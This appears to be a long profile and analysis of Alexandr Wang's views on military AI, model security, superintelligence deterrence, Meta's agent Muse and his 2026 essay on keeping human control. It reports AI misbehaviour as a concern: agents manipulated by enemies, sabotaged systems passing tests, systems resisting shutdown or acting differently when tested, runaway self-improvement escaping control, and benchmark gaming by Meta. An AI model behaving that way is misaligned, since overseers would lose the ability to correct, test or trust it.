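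If the press reports are right, people approved a strike that a slower check might have stopped. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, warns that AI errors can lead forces to mistake civilians for targets even with humans in the loop, and that many claims for military AI remain untested. Scale similarly warns in its own document that agents manipulated by an enemy could produce "plausible-but-wrong courses of action humans approve under tempo." Thunderforge's faster planning also gives users less time to check, though it doesn't pick individual targets. Other tools are moving closer to the strike. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

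### Testing and the safety institutes

Wang responds to these worries by arguing that testing has to come with deployment. At CSIS he placed himself between people who would never trust AI with military work and people who want it everywhere immediately. In the process he described, developers run a model through a huge number of simulated situations before deployment, perhaps a million, and score it on a set task in each. The task might be as simple as a math question or as hard as a legal review that requires searching the internet and a client's files. After deployment, they monitor the system in live use because it will face cases that nobody thought to simulate.

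Both checks are worth having, but neither would necessarily catch a failure like the one reported at Minab. A model can pass every test and still give a wrong answer because its map is old. Scale's 2026 document concedes that the standard measures of AI reliability are immature, and that a sabotaged system can look normal in routine tests and then fail in the rare cases that matter most. It also recommends tracing where important data came from, limiting what agents may do, and ensuring that people can carry on without them. Those measures are more relevant to stale intelligence and hurried approval. Scale sells testing as well as agents and was developing a test framework with the Pentagon's AI office, so requiring tests for every deployment would bring it more business.

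Scale had a similar stake in the government's AI safety institutes. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, chose Scale as its first outside evaluator of AI models. Wang told CSIS that people wrongly imagined these institutes as "cells of doomers." He saw them as testing bodies that were starting to set standards for how AI should perform and behave. Allen agreed, saying the staff he had met from the Japanese and Korean institutes were standards people.

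Wang supported the institutes partly for strategic reasons. Most countries have far less technical capacity than the United States, so American standards could shape how they use AI, help American companies sell to them and spread democratic values. This was a shrewd way to defend the institutes to an audience worried about China, but it offers less guidance on what an institute should do when a test shows that an American model is dangerous.

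### Stolen models and Chinese researchers

Wang also thinks the United States must protect its AI models from theft to stay ahead. A finished model's weights, the numbers that make it up, fit in a file, and anyone who copies that file gets the result of all the computing and data that went into the model. He told ChinaTalk that the laboratories' security was nowhere near good enough to protect their weights, and that without better security there was "no way that the United States will win."

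His example was Leon Ding, a Google engineer whose arrest had recently made the news. Wang said Ding took the design of an AI chip and some training code by pasting material into Apple Notes, saving it as PDFs and walking out. The case suggests that an insider could steal such material with little effort, but it doesn't show that anyone had stolen a leading model, since Ding didn't take model weights.

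Wang said that if very powerful AI seemed close, the government should lock down the laboratories, perhaps through an agency in charge of their security or a national laboratory that oversees them. He accepted that this would slow the commercial use of AI, because rivals can try to steal any system a company deploys. Although he didn't draw this conclusion, the same applies to the military. Each new command that runs a model is another place where it has to be protected, so his aim of securing AI conflicts with his aim of getting the military to adopt it fast.

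Once the laboratories were secure, Wang wanted the United States to take in as much top talent from China as possible, since China trains more high-end scientists and engineers than any other country. He said that most who leave dislike the Communist Party and don't go back, and that Beijing had begun steering students toward Russia and Europe for that reason. Wang's own parents emigrated from China and worked on American national security, yet he said he still has to open meetings with officials by explaining that he was born in Los Alamos.

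Schneider thought that harassing Chinese students at the border could do the country more harm than good, even if only ten graduates of Tsinghua, a leading Chinese university, stayed home as a result. Wang's order of priorities addresses part of this problem, because controls on copying files would have made Ding's theft harder without anyone having to consider where an engineer was born. But waiting could do harm, because researchers who settle elsewhere in the meantime may not come later.

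## Superintelligence: when it comes and who stays in control

Wang meant some of his proposals, such as locking down AI labs, for a time when very powerful AI seemed close. His friend Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that AI could match human researchers by about 2027 and then improve itself very quickly. On ChinaTalk in 2024, Wang gave a fast takeoff by that date a lower probability than Aschenbrenner did, because self-driving cars had taken ten years instead of the expected two.

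He knew that history well, since carmakers were Scale's first customers. But self-driving cars may be a poor guide to AI research. They have to cope with rare events on real roads, where a mistake can kill someone. Most AI research happens on computers, where a failed experiment usually wastes only time and electricity.

In July 2026, according to a machine-made summary of his talk at Y Combinator, Wang said that debates about when superintelligence would arrive would come to look shortsighted. He expected the next decade to bring more change than the last hundred years. On 22 November, he posted an essay on X titled "Superintelligence is Arriving." The quoted passages give no year for superintelligence, but he wrote that people's choices "over the next year" would have great consequences. That puts him much closer to Aschenbrenner's timetable than he was in 2024.

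### Deterrence instead of a Manhattan Project

In March 2025, while he still ran Scale, Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper on what governments should do about superintelligence. He wrote it with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. They argued against a Manhattan Project for AI, a crash government program to build superintelligence before anyone else. They reasoned that China would probably notice such a program and would not wait for the United States to gain permanent superiority. They thought China might race the United States or attack the project.

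Their alternative was deterrence, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the attempt. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks and could end by bombing data centers. This threat is meant to deter every country from trying. The paper also proposed keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and strengthening America's chip and drone industries.

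Strictly speaking, the paper doesn't contradict the national laboratory Wang had suggested on ChinaTalk the year before, because he wanted the laboratory mainly to stop theft and the paper opposed a race for monopoly. But Beijing might struggle to tell such a laboratory from a bid for monopoly, since a government that moves its best AI researchers into a guarded facility looks much like one starting a Manhattan Project.

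Deterrence also depends on each side seeing roughly what the other is doing. Satellite images can show large data centers but not a better training method. The tight security Wang wants would keep out the spies who might otherwise reassure China that no bid for control was under way, or warn it in time if one was.

### How he rebuilt Meta's laboratory

Three months after the paper came out, Wang moved to Meta and began building the technology it was about. Witman reports that Zuckerberg was unhappy with Llama 4's direction and was prepared to start again. The first principle in Wang's memo to Zuckerberg was "talent density", meaning that a small group of very good people matters more than a large staff. According to a summary by the developer community SuanNi, in *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, Wang told the Core Memory podcast that Llama 4 showed Meta's AI work had left the path of the leading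 laboratories.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has given a harsher account. Others had accused Meta of gaming benchmarks to make Llama 4 look more capable than it was, and LeCun said Zuckerberg then "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved," according to VnExpress' *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*.

At Meta Superintelligence Labs, Wang's new organization, TBD Lab trains the main models and FAIR, an older research group, continues its exploratory work. Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, leads the products team, and Daniel Gross is in charge of computing. Wang told Core Memory that his three principles were to treat superintelligence as imminent in every decision, to give technical people more say than commercial or political ones, and to make bold bets rather than small improvements.

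TBD Lab has about 100 researchers, who work in a part of Meta's headquarters that requires special badges, according to the Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge*. Their first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Wang called it an "appetizer" and admitted that it trailed rivals at coding. His claim that his team had built it from scratch in nine months annoyed some colleagues. People familiar with the project told the Financial Times that the team had reused code and data from Llama 4 after an effort to write an entirely new codebase ran into trouble.

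The team also used some outside open models in training, including Chinese ones. In 2024 Wang had called the best Chinese models copies of American ones. His laboratory's use of Chinese models two years later supports his later, higher estimate of China.

Muse, the personal agent, came next. The fullest account of its development is Wang's interview with David Senra, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *Alexandr Wang揭秘Muse诞生内幕* (2026). Early in 2026 Wang and Friedman spent weeks using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that could read their email and act for them. In February their team built a prototype in a week or two and showed it to Meta's board. The prototype was sometimes delightful but mostly unreliable.

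Fixing that took seven months. The team listed more than a hundred things a good personal agent should do and wrote a test for each, with a minimum score for launch. Wang said many versions of the model passed about eighty and failed twenty, so the team kept training. A specially trained Muse Spark 1.3 was the first version to pass them all. Fewer than 200 people in total worked on the model and the product.

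### What personal superintelligence means

Zuckerberg wants everyone to have a personal agent that understands their goals and works on them around the clock, according to Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*. Wang told Senra that AI should take over what people have to do so they have time for what they want to do. He thinks this suits Meta because people already use its apps for friends and hobbies, and because the company reaches 3.5 billion people a day.

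Wang told Cheeky Pint that his Muse, which he calls Oiler, buys him obscure teas from farms in Taiwan and Japan. Zuckerberg's Muse watches him through cameras in his gym and coaches his martial arts between rounds. Both services are useful, and the coaching is technically difficult, but neither is yet close to superintelligence. Meta uses the term for both the product it sells now and the much stronger system it hopes to build.

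Wang's forecasts for general audiences have been mostly cheerful. On Theo Von's podcast he said AI would create jobs as well as change existing ones. He told TBPN that teenagers should spend their time "vibe coding," which means describing software to an AI that writes it, because thousands of hours with the tools would give them an advantage. He expected that within five years AI would be able to produce all the code he had ever written. On Shawn Ryan's show he said he wanted to wait to have children until brain implants such as Neuralink's worked, because young brains would adapt to them best. That is a personal hope about an unproven technology, but it also suggests he expects people to need help keeping up. His coding advice looks less sound now that he has said, at Y Combinator, that groups of agents at Meta outperformed teams of engineers and that "vision and ambition" will be the scarce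 resources of the future.

### One winner or many

At CSIS, Wang warned of a possible winner-take-all race between countries. The Cheeky Pint episode with Zuckerberg has a chapter titled "Why AI won't be winner-take-all," but the show chose that title, and it doesn't indicate whether Wang, Zuckerberg or the host, John Collison, makes the argument.

Wang told the Core Memory podcast that the contest for consumers was far from over because the lead kept changing. OpenAI led early, then Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, surged, and Google could put its Gemini models in front of its enormous existing audience. At Y Combinator, he described a future with billions of personal agents and perhaps billions of businesses on Meta's platforms, rather than one AI in control of everything.

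These views can fit with his warning at CSIS, since companies may keep overtaking one another while their country stays ahead. They also fit his changing interests, because a government that fears a winner-take-all race buys more from Scale, while a company that is catching up, as Meta was, needs to believe the race is still open. But Wang also told Core Memory that only companies with huge amounts of compute could train leading models and that the rest would have to build on those models, which would make the race less open.

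If recursive self-improvement lets the first laboratory to automate its research pull steadily away from the others, three years of changing leaders will be little help in predicting who leads in the fourth.

### The essay of November 2026

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked it out with Anthropic's model Claude. According to *Superintelligence* (Sola, 2026), the proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community confirmed the next day that it proves the right statement. Two days after the announcement, Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, published an essay in which he wrote that building an atomic bomb was "a homework problem" by comparison.

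Wang reasoned from the proof that if AI can help solve one of the hardest problems people have ever set themselves, a lack of raw intelligence no longer holds it back in other fields. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, quotes him as naming the remaining obstacles as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation." Wang also wrote that models are "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research." Kanchwala (2026), in *‘Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI’*, paraphrases his fear that research could move too fast for people to understand or monitor.

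Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" and "equally hard" to imagine them controlling a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field," according to Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. But he called it lazy thinking to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its safety is left to work out. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. He wanted the industry to leave its default path and build technology that gives everyone more agency.

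Sola objects that success in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over to medicine or public policy. A computer can check a proof, but a treatment has to be tested on patients. Wang partly allows for this by listing experimentation among the obstacles. What he calls "know-how" is close to the frontier data he spent years trying to collect at Scale. In 2024 he thought the shortage of that data was serious, but he now seems to regard it as a practical detail. The proof justifies some of that change, because it shows that a model can get very far in a field with a reliable way to check its work. Much of AI research also has such a check, since researchers can test whether a new training method produces a better model.

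### LeCun's doubts

LeCun disagrees with Wang about the technology. He has argued since the start of the ChatGPT era that making language models bigger won't lead to superintelligence, according to Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026). In January 2026 he also called Wang "inexperienced" and said Wang didn't fully understand researchers. Wang had briefly been LeCun's boss, though LeCun said he took no direction from him.

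Wang answered the personal criticism lightly. Business Insider's *Alexandr Wang wants AI's feuding leaders to take a chill pill* (2026) reports that he told Core Memory he had met LeCun in India a few weeks later, and that LeCun had since congratulated the lab on Muse Spark. He described LeCun as outspoken and said he hoped relations in the field would improve as superintelligence came closer.

After the November essay, LeCun returned to the technical argument. He said today's systems still fail at driving and at many physical tasks that even children can do, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026). He is right that they fall well short of people in the physical world, but Wang's main fear doesn't depend on robots. An AI that could do all of a laboratory's research on a computer would be enough to start the cycle Wang describes,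 even if it couldn't do physical tasks.

### Reactions and his reply

The post had more than 8 million views within half a day. Jon Favreau, President Obama's former speechwriter, called it "f—ing madness" and wanted elected officials to stop the labs from giving machines control of humanity. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly asked how many more warnings it would take to get a proper response. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Elon Musk endorsed the warning, and Schmidt, Wang's co-author on deterrence, praised it.

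Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were not responding to Wang, although press coverage often presents the three as debating each other. Altman said on 18 November, four days before the essay, that people shouldn't willingly let AI decide humanity's direction. Amodei spoke on 25 November in response to an Axios report that some of his employees favored giving superintelligent AI some decision-making power. He denied wanting that and distinguished between governing a society and finishing a task such as designing a cancer drug. All three say people should stay in charge, but Altman treats control mainly as something people might choose to give away, while Wang worries that they could lose it without choosing to. A promise not to hand over control wouldn't prevent that kind of loss.

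Wang wrote back to Favreau the same day: "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable." He said Meta was investing more in safety every day and had rigorous processes for each step. He pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months as evidence of leadership. He also cited Zuckerberg's call for all labs, including Meta's, to use "the vast majority of compute" to serve people rather than for recursive self-improvement.

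If Wang meant the seven months spent on the Muse agent, the delay is weak evidence. He told Senra that the time went into making the product reliable enough for customers to like. A more reliable agent is safer in some ways, because it is less likely to buy the wrong thing or delete someone's email, but Meta had strong commercial reasons to wait. If he meant a separate safety delay to one of the models, the coverage of his reply includes nothing about what Meta found or fixed.

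On Core Memory, Wang gave a better example, in which a test result did change a decision. He said Meta had kept Muse Spark closed, instead of publishing its weights as it had with Llama, because the model set off safety checks for biology and chemistry, hacking and loss of control. But the result only stopped publication. Meta still put the model into its own products, and people inside the company say Wang favored closed models anyway. He has also set up a safety team called TBA, for "To Be Aligned." According to SuanNi's summary, he also stressed model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people should protect, but the summary includes no policy of his on it.

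### Limits, spending and China

The essay calls for more work on safety, alignment and security, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026). The quoted passages don't specify how much self-improvement would be too much, who would measure it, or what would happen to a laboratory that went too far. Others have made more specific proposals. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, is drafting a company code that would forbid systems from resisting shutdown or behaving differently when they detect a test. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep a way to turn their systems off. Neither Lichtenberg nor Giella reports Wang backing a law.

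Zuckerberg's compute proposal comes closest to a rule, because governments could in principle measure how much computing a company uses for research and how much for customers. But so far it is only a call, with no figure attached and nobody to check compliance. Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from a forecast of at least $115 billion at the start of the year. This doesn't by itself contradict the warning, because serving agents to billions of people would take a great many chips, but it does make "the vast majority" a loose promise. If Meta reserved 90% of a $140 billion budget for customers, it would have $14 billion left for everything else, and it could move chips from one use to the other.

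The proposal also doesn't address Wang's second fear. If people can't control a system a thousand times smarter than they are, it makes little difference whether it came from a runaway cycle or from ordinary research. Giving everyone a copy wouldn't give them control over it. Personal superintelligence can increase people's agency only if it stays much weaker than the superintelligence in the essay, or if somebody works out how to control the stronger kind. Zuckerberg's answer, in an essay that August, was a balance of power through "delivering superintelligence to everyone." That might stop one company or government from dominating the rest, but it assumes the systems do what their owners want.

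The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a broader version of this complaint in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026). He argues that AI leaders who reject a handover have no workable alternative, and that the only one he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI at all. Wang's statement that the path is not inevitable leaves room for that choice, though Wang's job is to build superintelligence.

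Competition with China makes any limit harder. Wang spent years arguing that the United States must not lose its lead, which for the best models is now only about six months. An American slowdown longer than that could erase the lead unless China slowed too, and Zuckerberg's call doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. "Superintelligence Strategy" relied on the threat of sabotage to hold back both countries. In the coverage of his essay and his reply to Favreau, Wang mentions neither the paper nor China.
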